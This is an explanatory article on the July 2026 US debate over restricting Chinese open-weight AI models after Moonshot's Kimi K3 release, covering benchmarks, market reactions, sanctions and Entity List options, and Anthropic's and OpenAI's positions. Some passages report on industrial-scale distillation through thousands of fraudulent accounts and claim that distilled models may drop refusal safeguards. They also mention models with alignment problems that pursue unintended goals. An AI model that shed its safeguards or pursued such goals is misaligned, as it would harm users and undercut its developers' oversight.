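# Silicon Valley's dispute over restricting Chinese AI models, July 2026

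## Chinese open-weight models and the release of Kimi K3

In July 2026 the American technology industry split over whether Washington should restrict Chinese AI models. The immediate cause was Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released on July 16. It performed nearly as well as the best American models and cost much less to use, and within eleven days anyone could download it. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, threatened sanctions on Chinese AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, had warned the government about their Chinese competitors. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and nearly 200 startups argued that American firms should stay free to use Chinese models.

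A New York Times report of July 25 brought the dispute to a general readership. The Business Times of Singapore carried it a day later as *Silicon Valley divided over restricting Chinese AI as China closes gap* (2026). Semafor had described the same split on July 23, in *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). The New York Times put Anthropic and OpenAI in one camp, which holds that AI is too dangerous to develop in the open, and "the rest of the tech industry" in the other. It also reported, citing five people close to the discussions, that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied regulators about Chinese models. The two-camp description is a little too simple, because someone can believe that companies should publish their models and still want Chinese ones kept out of American offices.

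### Open-weight, closed and open-source models

An AI model of this kind is a very large file of numbers. Developers call these numbers parameters or weights, and they train the model by adjusting them until it gives good answers. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the file containing its weights. Customers send text to servers run by the developer or a partner and receive answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest American models on sale in July, both work this way. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file so that others can download, run and modify it. "Open source" is strictly a narrower term. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a Harvard guest lecture, reserves it for models whose makers also release the training data and code. By that standard, almost nothing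 in this dispute is open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none included the training data information required by the formal definition. Executives and reporters still say "open source", and in most of their quotations it means open-weight.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* that a closed model is easier to deploy because the developer maintains it, while a company that runs an open model on its own systems has more control over sensitive data but must pay for the machines and upkeep.

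The choice between using a developer's own service and downloading the weights matters much more for a Chinese model. An American firm that uses Kimi K3 through Moonshot's app or its API (which lets other companies' software call the model) sends its text to a Chinese company. If the firm downloads the weights and runs them on servers in Virginia, its text need not reach Moonshot. An American hosting company can also run the model and rent out access. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, lists results from tests of earlier Kimi models that it ran through two such hosts, Fireworks and Together. Many of the alarmed statements from July are about sending data to China, and they apply much more directly to Moonshot's own service than to a downloaded copy.

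Distillation means training one model to imitate the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. American labs do it too, but Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of industrial-scale distillation, which means collecting a rival's outputs in bulk against its terms, often through many fake accounts.

### What Moonshot released

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 eleven days before releasing its weights. The launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), offered the model through the company's own apps and API and said the weights would follow by July 27. Until then, outside developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves, as Axios noted on launch day in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot met the deadline and also published a technical report and, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*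 (2026), some of the software it uses to run AI at scale.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Moonshot says made it the largest open model yet. It is a "mixture of experts", in which most of the network consists of 896 separate blocks. For each token (the unit of text that a model processes, about three-quarters of an English word), a routing mechanism picks 16 of them. Only about 104 billion parameters are therefore active at a time, which reduces the computation needed per token. The whole model still has to fit in memory, and Moonshot recommends spreading it over 64 or more AI chips. Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told Ji and Pedone in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that running it well takes Nvidia hardware that costs $4 million to $6 million a rack. Anyone can download the model, but most firms that want to run it on American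 soil will rent it from a host.

Moonshot AI said Kimi K3's overall performance "still trails" Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores in the company's *Kimi K3* model card support this, though the margins are often small. A selection follows, with higher scores being better in every row.

| Test | What it measures | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (no tools) | Expert-level questions | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
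| CritPt | Research-level physics | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| FrontierSWE | Hard software projects | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| SWE-Marathon | Very long coding tasks | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (rating) | Professional work | 1686 | 1747 | 1736 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |

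Kimi K3 was strongest at coding, where it outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on seven of the card's nine tests and Fable 5 on three. Some of those wins should be treated with caution. On SWE-Marathon, where Kimi K3 came first, Fable 5 "hit fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks, meaning that the service downgraded the request instead of giving it to the full model. Moonshot concedes that this may have lowered Fable's score. Moonshot ran some of the comparisons itself, while others, such as the GDPval-AA ratings, come from outside testers.

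The outside reaction was less restrained than Moonshot's post. Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between unlabelled answers, put Kimi K3 ahead of both American leaders in front-end coding, which means building web pages and app screens. In Arena's general text ranking, Kimi K3 placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. On July 17, Axios went well beyond Moonshot's claims with the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

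Some commentators were more sceptical. Weinbach called Kimi K3 a "good model" but thought OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna was better and more reliable about facts. Others on social media suspected "benchmaxxing", training a model to do well on standard tests at the expense of ordinary use. A week after the launch, two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published some evidence that the model's abilities were uneven. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved writing attacks on the Chrome browser's code engine, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while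 the best models did so 20 times on average. These results put Kimi K3 well behind the best models at hacking, but they do not establish benchmaxxing, since a model can be really good at making web pages and poor at breaking into networks.

Z.ai, another Chinese startup, released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on the simulated network in the government tests, so Kimi K3 was clearly better at hacking than the best open-weight model of a month before. Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, on July 19, three days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. A measure against Moonshot alone would have left American firms free to use other Chinese models.

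### Chip shares and the DeepSeek precedent

Much of the alarm in July came from the stock market. On Friday morning, July 17, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks the large chip companies, fell 3.9%. *US stocks plunge as concerns of ‘DeepSeek 2.0’ hit chipmakers* (Leon and Stamm) reported that Moonshot's "surprise breakthrough" had triggered the selloff. The index recovered more than half of that loss to close down 1.6%, while Nvidia fell 2.2%, according to *Chip stock pullback sparks worries about AI rally strength, leveraged trades* (Cherian, Ahmed and Krauskopf). The index lost about 10% that week, its worst in more than a year, and ended just over 20% below its late-June peak. *Wall Street’s favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market* (Vlastelica, 2026) reported that it fell 21% in July, its worst month since October 2008.

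Kimi K3 worsened the week's selloff in chip stocks and became associated with it, but the dates make it hard to blame the model for most of the losses. Chip stocks had already dropped 4.3% on Thursday, Reuters reported in *Wall Street ends lower as chip weakness offsets solid earnings, economic data* (2026), and on Friday morning a JPMorgan strategist was still describing Kimi K3 as an "overnight headline". Investors had other reasons to sell. Results from TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, had revived doubts about AI spending, Google's next flagship model was months late, according to a news report, and many traders had bought chip shares with borrowed money. The index was also still up more than 60% for the year, so investors had large profits to take.

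The name "DeepSeek 2.0" refers to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before answering. An analysis that month by Ege Erdil, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Shares in Nvidia and other chip companies fell sharply because investors thought that if good AI needed less computing power, demand for chips would fall.

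That theory has not held up well, since the big technology companies raised their AI spending afterwards. By July 2026, Morgan Stanley thought the total could pass $1 trillion in 2027. Steve Hou of the research firm Silicon Data nonetheless told Ji and Pedone that a second shock could hurt more than the first. If open models catch up, American labs will have to charge less, and the labs' future income is what justifies the data centers. "We've built a whole lot more," he said. This argument is better than the one from 2025 because it does not depend on anyone needing fewer chips.

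### How far behind the Chinese models are

People on every side of the dispute cite figures for how many months Chinese or open-weight models are behind American ones. The usual method is to take an open model's score on a set of tests, find the first closed model on public sale that scored as high, and count the days between the two releases.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights were released on July 27. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 on April 23, so by this measure Kimi K3 offered in late July what American customers could first buy in late April. DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind at its release. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into its own index, estimated in May that the best open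 models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other methods give much longer gaps, even for the same model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in the spring of 2026, is 2.2 months behind according to the online tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which also relies on Artificial Analysis scores. That is the smallest gap the tracker has recorded. CAISI tested the model in April and put it about eight months behind, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026). The choice of tests probably accounts for much of the difference. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests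 with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so results on secret questions deserve more weight.

In July, Axios compared CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek was eight months behind with Kimi K3's early rankings and concluded that the American lead might have collapsed. Some of that collapse came from switching to a different measure, and Kimi K3 was still far behind on CAISI's own hacking tests. Semafor reported in August that the UK institute put the best open models four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities (*Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026). The gap had been six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's estimate for cyber in October was six to seven months.

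The trackers also disagree about whether the gap is steadily closing. Epoch AI's general estimate rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The LessWrong analysis found the smallest gap around the release of DeepSeek-R1, while the online tracker puts the gap near ten months just before that release and much narrower since. In July 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models were probably about three to four months behind on broad public measures, and further behind in hacking.

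The latest figure is almost the same. On December 3, 2026, Raschka put the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed models on public sale. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 29 days had passed since then. The lag grows every day until someone releases a better open model, then drops at once, so accurate figures from different dates can differ by a month. It also leaves out models the American labs have built but not released, so the gap between the labs themselves may be longer.

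In Raschka's comparison, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. By that measure, an American company that wants to run a model on its own machines but isn't allowed to use a Chinese one has to use AI about three months older.

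## The sanctions threat and the other restrictions considered

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions twice in two days, both times conditionally. On Tuesday, July 21, he told Fox Business that the administration supports open-source models, but "what we do not support is IP theft". If overseas developers were stealing from American companies, he said, "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft", according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). He also said officials were finding "watermarks of our US large language models" on many Chinese ones, presumably meaning recognisable traces of an American model in a Chinese model's answers. The Next Web's *Washington wants to sanction Chinese AI for 'theft'* reports that he promised action within weeks.

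Those remarks were about Chinese models in general, but the next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable." He added that Moonshot had done so to develop Kimi K3. Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026) reported the accusation the same day. Kratsios said Moonshot had built an internal platform to distill American models on a large scale. He also accused it of acquiring servers in Thailand with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips, which American export rules restrict (Quartz, 2026). Moonshot has denied distilling K3 from other companies' models.

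Bessent posted his own message within hours, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). He wrote that "Open source is not open season on American IP" and that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when Chinese firms carry out "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks that cross the line into IP theft". Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, and Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, made similar accusations that week.

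Bessent threatened developers that the government finds to have stolen from American labs, not Chinese models as a class. Neither of his statements applied to a Chinese company that had trained its model without covertly copying an American one. This was easy to miss at the time. On Monday, July 20, Axios had reported that the administration might ban advanced Chinese models, and officials then distanced themselves from the report. On Tuesday evening, Semafor ran the headline *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026), although sanctions apply to companies and people, not models.

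In the same post, Kratsios wrote that "legitimate AI distillation" plays "a vital role" in open innovation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* concluded that the administration was treating small-scale or authorised distillation as a normal part of the business, and only industrial-scale distillation as theft.

This was little comfort to Moonshot, because Bessent's condition on Tuesday was "if we see", and on Wednesday the White House said it had seen what he described. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, a newsletter on the legal site Lawfare, read the posts as a "strong, coordinated signal" and thought the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. Neither official had announced a listing.

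### The measures under discussion

Bessent named two measures in public, sanctions and the Entity List, and anonymous sources told reporters about others. Axios' July 20 report, *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, described a security advisory, supply-chain rules, an order making hosts liable for security, and changes to government procurement. The New York Times also reported a possible bar on American cloud companies dealing with the developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* (2026). These measures would have very different effects on an American firm that already has a Chinese model on its own machines.

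When Bessent posted, the weights of Kimi K3 had not been released, but American firms were already using earlier Chinese models. The Associated Press reported in April, in PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, that the company behind the coding tool Cursor had acknowledged building a product on one of Moonshot's models. No American order could stop a company in Beijing from putting a model's weights online. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out that no prohibition can recall weights a firm has already downloaded. But a government can make it illegal or expensive to keep using them.

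**Treasury sanctions** rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The law lets a president who has declared a national emergency freeze property in which a foreign company has an interest and forbid Americans to do business with that company. If Moonshot were sanctioned, American firms would have to stop paying for its app or API.

The position of a firm running a downloaded copy is less clear. It may not pay or send Moonshot anything, but it does use the model under a licence from Moonshot. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supports using these powers but expects full sanctions to reach payments, hosting arrangements and licensing relationships, and to raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese weights. It says Treasury should issue general licences, which are standing permissions for a class of transactions, and give firms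 time to wind down. Without such measures, a cautious legal department would probably tell the engineers to switch models, whatever a court might eventually decide.

**The Entity List** is an odd way to restrict Chinese AI models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the list. American companies need a licence to ship goods, software or technology to any firm on it, and the bureau will probably refuse one. The list therefore covers exports to Moonshot, but downloading a Moonshot model is an import. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls it "puzzling" to impose export controls on imports.

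A listing could still curb use of a firm's models, because working with a developer usually means sending it something. For example, an American company that wanted Moonshot's engineers to help adapt K3 to its systems would have to show them code and technical details, some of which could count as an export. Cloud providers and firms that route requests to Chinese models would also have to screen their dealings with the listed company and its affiliates.

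Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 also affects large hosts. It requires any company that sells access to models and has total revenue above $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would not forbid such an agreement, but a big American company might well decide not to sign one. In the longer run, a developer cut off from American chips and software would find it harder to build its next model.

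Axios's claim that a listing would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license" looks too strong for downloaded models. Commerce put the Chinese developer Z.ai on the Entity List under its older name, Zhipu, but American coding platforms, including Cursor, have still built its models into their products. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the American site where developers share models, ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to investigate a break-in. Judging by these cases, a firm that already had the weights of a listed company's model could keep using them much as before.

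**Supply-chain rules** could directly forbid the use of Chinese models. Under its information and communications technology and services (ICTS) programme, Commerce can prohibit technology from companies subject to a foreign adversary's control. It could bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or routing traffic to Chinese APIs. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* gives two precedents. In June 2024 Commerce prohibited the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus maker. It reasoned that Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services, and that antivirus software has privileged access to a customer's machines. In January 2025 it took a broader approach with connected cars, prohibiting a defined category of technology if a company under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction had designed, developed or supplied it.

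A restriction based on the Kaspersky case would name Moonshot or another developer. One based on the car rule could cover every Chinese model, making it the closest of these options to a blanket ban. Whether companies could keep existing copies would depend on the rule's wording. Commerce stopped Kaspersky's sales and updates but did not penalise customers who kept the software, and a rule on AI models could make the same exception. If it did not, the government would have to find out which companies were running a model on their private servers. That would be hard, although large companies tend to obey such rules even when nobody checks.

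**A bar on cloud companies dealing with the developers** would restrict hosts but not firms that run the weights on their own hardware. Commerce could write it as a supply-chain rule, or Treasury could get much the same result through sanctions. Because of the licence term about separate agreements, the largest American hosts could not lawfully sell access to K3. The bar would also presumably stop Chinese developers from renting American servers. A firm that rents bare servers and loads the model itself would probably be unaffected, since its cloud provider has no dealings with Moonshot, but a strict rule could cover it.

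This measure is stronger than it sounds, because most American companies can use K3 in the United States only through a host. If the hosts drop K3, those companies lose access to it, even though they are still free to download the file.

In the version that Axios's source described, the White House considered **a rule on host liability**, an executive order that would let American companies host a Chinese model only if they guaranteed its security and took liability for a breach. An executive order can bind private companies only where Congress has given the president the power, which in this case would likely come from ICTS or IEEPA.

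This would reverse the present arrangement. Microsoft says in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, including the Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves customers to assess the risk. It is hard to see how any host could honestly guarantee the security of a model with trillions of parameters, whoever made it. A host would either charge a lot for taking the risk or stop offering the model. A firm running its own copy would face the same requirement only if the order counted it as a host.

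**A security advisory** would not be legally binding. The National Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director considered issuing one in 2025 to warn about threats from Chinese AI labs. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, on how a warning could still work: "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off." A bank that ignored an official warning and then had a breach would have to justify its decision to its supervisors, so it would probably remove even a copy of a Chinese model that runs safely on its own machines. A startup with no regulator could ignore the advisory.

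Ball also thought the government should avoid scaring the big cloud companies away from serving Chinese models, because startups would then turn to "sketchier providers". "There's a happy middle ground here," he wrote. His employer sells closed models that compete with the Chinese ones.

Under **procurement limits**, Washington could forbid federal agencies to use Chinese models and require contractors not to use them in government work. A company that sells nothing to the government could keep its copy of a model. A contractor would have to remove the model or keep it separate from that work, and might need to ask the same of its suppliers, because code that a startup writes can end up with a defense contractor. Such limits can start as guidance and later become binding. SP 800-171, a federal guideline on protecting sensitive but unclassified information, did so and is now a condition of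 defense contracts.

Officials also floated less formal ideas, including warning letters from financial regulators, disclosure requirements and summonses before hostile congressional committees. One of Axios's sources doubted there would ever be a single dramatic ban. "What's actually happening is slower and more durable," the source said, pointing to procurement rules, Entity List threats and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models.

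### Earlier attempts and why they stalled

Most of these ideas predated Kimi K3. According to Axios, Commerce considered putting several Chinese AI labs on the Entity List in 2025, and that summer it circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open-source models. The advisory and the host-liability order were also under discussion. Officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation "killed all of those efforts". Axios relied on one unnamed source close to the administration for most of this and on another for the draft rules. Neither the White House nor Commerce answered its questions.

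Axios thought the proposals had a better chance in July 2026 because some people who had stopped them, including former White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) had described Krishnan as preparing to leave and David Sacks, the investor who had been Trump's AI czar, as stepping back from daily involvement. Kimi K3 and new worries about cybersecurity then gave the national security hawks a fresh argument.

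Restrictions can also stall after they are approved. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported in mid-June that an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but that Commerce had never published the additions. A senior State Department official had told Reuters the year before that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to get advanced American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia.

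Reuters' sources attributed the delay to diplomacy, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees the list, had avoided adding Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. The wider record fits this account. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) reports that Commerce added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but that by June 26, 2026, it had added none for eight months, the longest gap since 2008.

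Axios and Reuters may both be right, since one official can oppose a ban because it would hurt American startups while another holds back a listing because a summit is coming. The DeepSeek case matters more for judging Bessent's threat. The committee had already done its work on DeepSeek, which American labs accused of distillation, and Commerce still did not act. Treasury only sometimes has a seat on that committee, and it does not publish the Entity List. When Bessent put Entity List designations "on the table", he was threatening a measure that Commerce controls and had declined to use on Chinese firms for most of a year.

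The campaign against distillation had proceeded separately since the spring. On April 22 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models and create a public list of them. The Entity List committee would then vote on whether to add those companies to the Entity List, and the president could impose sanctions but would not have to.

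A day later Kratsios signed a memorandum promising to share information with American labs and to "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The State Department told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third lab, MiniMax. Neither step imposed any immediate penalty on the Chinese companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press at the time that Trump might not want to upset relations with Xi Jinping, China's leader.

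Kimi K3 made an existing argument much more urgent. The day before Moonshot launched the model, Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Washington confronts China's open-source models* that by mid-July people in Washington had been expecting a White House move on Chinese open models for weeks. Semafor reported that an unnamed senior official at a July 14 briefing had not ruled out further executive action and had mentioned "plenty of ongoing work".

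### Who held which view

WIRED published the fullest account of the competing positions the week after Bessent's X post, relying partly on unnamed sources. A senior White House official told the magazine that "it's not an argument with two sides, it's an argument with ten sides". WIRED described Bessent as having "perhaps the most aggressive stance" on Chinese AI and distillation. Luke Pettit, an assistant secretary, was carrying out Bessent's plans at Treasury.

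Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, also took a hard line. He and his chief of staff, Lara Smith, had focused on stopping Chinese labs from training on American models. But he told reporters on July 14 that the president's plans depended on "securing and bolstering our open-source ecosystem". Kratsios had made the accusation against Moonshot, and Greer and Helberg had backed the charge of theft, but their public statements do not show how far any of them wanted to go beyond punishing theft.

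Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held a middle position. He was willing to use government controls, and had imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, but he was more relaxed about Chinese models than Cairncross. On July 23, the day his department's testers and their British counterparts published their assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability, Lutnick wrote on X that K3 did worse than the leading American models on key tests. Sacks, who could still speak directly to the president, agreed with Lutnick and wanted the government to leave open models alone.

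Bessent had told colleagues that the United States and its allies must develop their own open-weight models faster or lose to China, and Lutnick had been considering incentives for the top American labs to release some. But they differed over how harshly to act against the Chinese developers in the meantime. Bessent also had to consider his role as the senior official for trade relations with China. He was due to lead the American side in AI talks with Beijing in September, the month of Xi's planned visit to the White House.

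MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, took Bessent's Fox Business remarks as a sign of a tougher approach to those talks. He may well have meant the sanctions threat partly for bargaining, since a government cannot offer to hold back a penalty it has already imposed. But he could also have wanted the sanctions and seen an advantage in waiting to impose them.

Bessent, Lutnick and Cairncross took their proposals to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who vetted them before they reached Trump. WIRED wrote that her decision is invariably final. As of July 26, the administration had not announced sanctions on Moonshot, an Entity listing or any of the broader rules.

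## Anthropic and OpenAI: the case for acting against Chinese labs

No American AI company or executive appears to have publicly endorsed Bessent's threat of sanctions in July 2026, though other officials backed him. Anthropic and OpenAI never publicly asked for the penalties he named, but they had provided much of the argument for acting against Chinese labs. Anthropic had spent months telling Washington that those labs were stealing from it.

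Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, came closest to an endorsement. After Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, Heck thanked him on X and called illicit distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage", according to Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026). She wrote that Anthropic would "continue to crack down on it" and work with the administration and Congress. Bessent had made theft the condition for sanctions, so Heck was in effect agreeing that Moonshot had met it, but she did not mention sanctions or the Entity List. In April, she had similarly called Kratsios's memorandum on distillation "an important move", according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

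Anthropic did ask for one specific penalty. In a June 10 letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, it accused operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 28.8 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Standard (2026). *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Heck urged Congress to penalise such behaviour through "export controls on advanced American compute", which mainly means chips.

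Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official who ran export controls, told Osmonbekov that the existing rules do not cover distillation: "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model." Heck's request makes more sense as a way to limit what a lab can do with the answers it collects, because the lab still needs chips to train on them. Wolf also mentioned the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to foreign use of American technology through the cloud. The bill was still in committee in late June.

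The clearest support for sanctions powers came from outside the industry. On June 30, the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) endorsed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which it said includes use of the Entity List and blocking sanctions. Alon Yamin, who runs the plagiarism-detection company Copyleaks, told Nextgov that more regulation would probably be needed but that distillation is "hard to police". He added that critics would point out that American labs had themselves trained on copyrighted work without permission.

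### The case against industrial-scale distillation

One complaint is about money. In February 2026 OpenAI told American lawmakers that Chinese companies were making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on what it and other US labs had developed, according to The Express Tribune (2026). An American lab pays for the research, including the experiments that fail. A rival that trains on the answers of the lab's models avoids some of that cost and can charge less for an imitation of the lab's product.

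Anthropic put more weight on safety. Labs train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with making a biological weapon, and Anthropic argued in February that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep those safeguards. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Just Security recounts, and had concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Such a focus would make Anthropic's argument plausible, because a model trained on millions of good answers about code will get better at code but may learn very little about when to refuse. A Chinese lab could still add refusals of its own.

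The labs also had a strategic argument. Washington restricts sales of advanced chips partly to slow Chinese AI, but distillation lets Chinese labs build better models with the chips they have. In May, during Trump's trip to China, Anthropic published a policy paper that presented distillation as a key challenge in US-China competition, according to LawAI, a legal research group.

These arguments support acting against companies that copy. They give no reason to stop an American startup from using a Chinese model whose developer copied nothing, and only an indirect reason to stop it from using Kimi K3.

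### Amodei's post of July 27

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew the same distinction in a post on the company's website late on Monday, July 27. Nvidia, Microsoft and others had issued the open-weights letter the previous Friday, urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Critics including Sacks had accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," Amodei wrote. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them.

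Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, then use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people far more deeply. He named the Chinese Communist Party as the most capable threat, though not the only one. To a lesser degree, he also worries that people might use a powerful model for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the model might have serious alignment problems, pursuing goals its developers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models from any country may be riskier in this respect, because developers can hardly monitor their use and cannot withdraw them after release.

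Amodei argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would address neither fear. It makes no difference to China's military whether American businesses use a model, or whether anyone can download it. The most dangerous model might be one that a lab trains in secret and gives only to the People's Liberation Army and the Ministry of State Security. A ban would not prevent misuse either, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses" and everyone else could still download the model. He conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal".

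This is a strong argument against a ban meant to address those two dangers. It does not apply to restrictions proposed for other reasons, such as the fear that a Chinese model contains a hidden flaw that could harm the companies using it.

Amodei asked for three other measures.

Amodei's first proposal in the post is **chip controls**. He wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. He bases this on scaling laws, the observed pattern that AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. China can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so he thinks it cannot build more powerful models than America's without American chips. Controls would also make it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law, which would indirectly reduce the danger of misuse.

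Kratsios's claim about Moonshot's servers in Thailand, if true, would support Amodei's complaint about smuggling. It would also mean that the existing controls do a poor job of stopping it.

**Action against industrial-scale distillation** follows from the chip argument. Distillation takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch, so it partly defeats the controls. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese models "within a few months of the US frontier", but not level with or ahead of American ones. The gap on broad public measures in July was three to four months, which is consistent with his view but does not show how Chinese labs narrowed it.

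If distillation only helps a lab follow the leaders, it cannot by itself produce the Chinese lead that Amodei fears most. He presumably thinks a lab that is a few months behind is much more likely to overtake them than one that is years behind, especially if it later gets more chips.

Amodei was also vague about the remedy. He called for "policy interventions to deter this behavior" and agreed with the open-weights letter that targeted legal and commercial frameworks should deal with distillation. He neither asked for sanctions on Moonshot nor ruled them out, and his wording could cover either sanctions or much milder measures.

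**Mandatory safety testing** would apply to all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Testers would check for dangerous hacking and biology abilities and for alignment problems. Less capable models, including those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei does not want the government to decide in advance that open models are too dangerous. He pointed to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separate modules as one promising way to make open-weight models safer.

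Testing is the hardest of the three to apply to a company in Beijing. Amodei acknowledged that it would have to be global to work, with even the Chinese Communist Party taking part. He thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI.

Even if China did not agree, American law could restrict the hosts and businesses that use Chinese models. Amodei did not explain what should happen to a model that fails the tests or never takes them. If American companies were barred from using such a model, mandatory testing could end up banning some Chinese open-weight models, even though Amodei opposes banning them as a class.

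### Why Anthropic did not sign the letter

By the time Amodei wrote, Anthropic was the only leading American lab that had declined to sign the open-weights letter. Google and OpenAI had also not signed at first, but both did over the weekend of July 25–26, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

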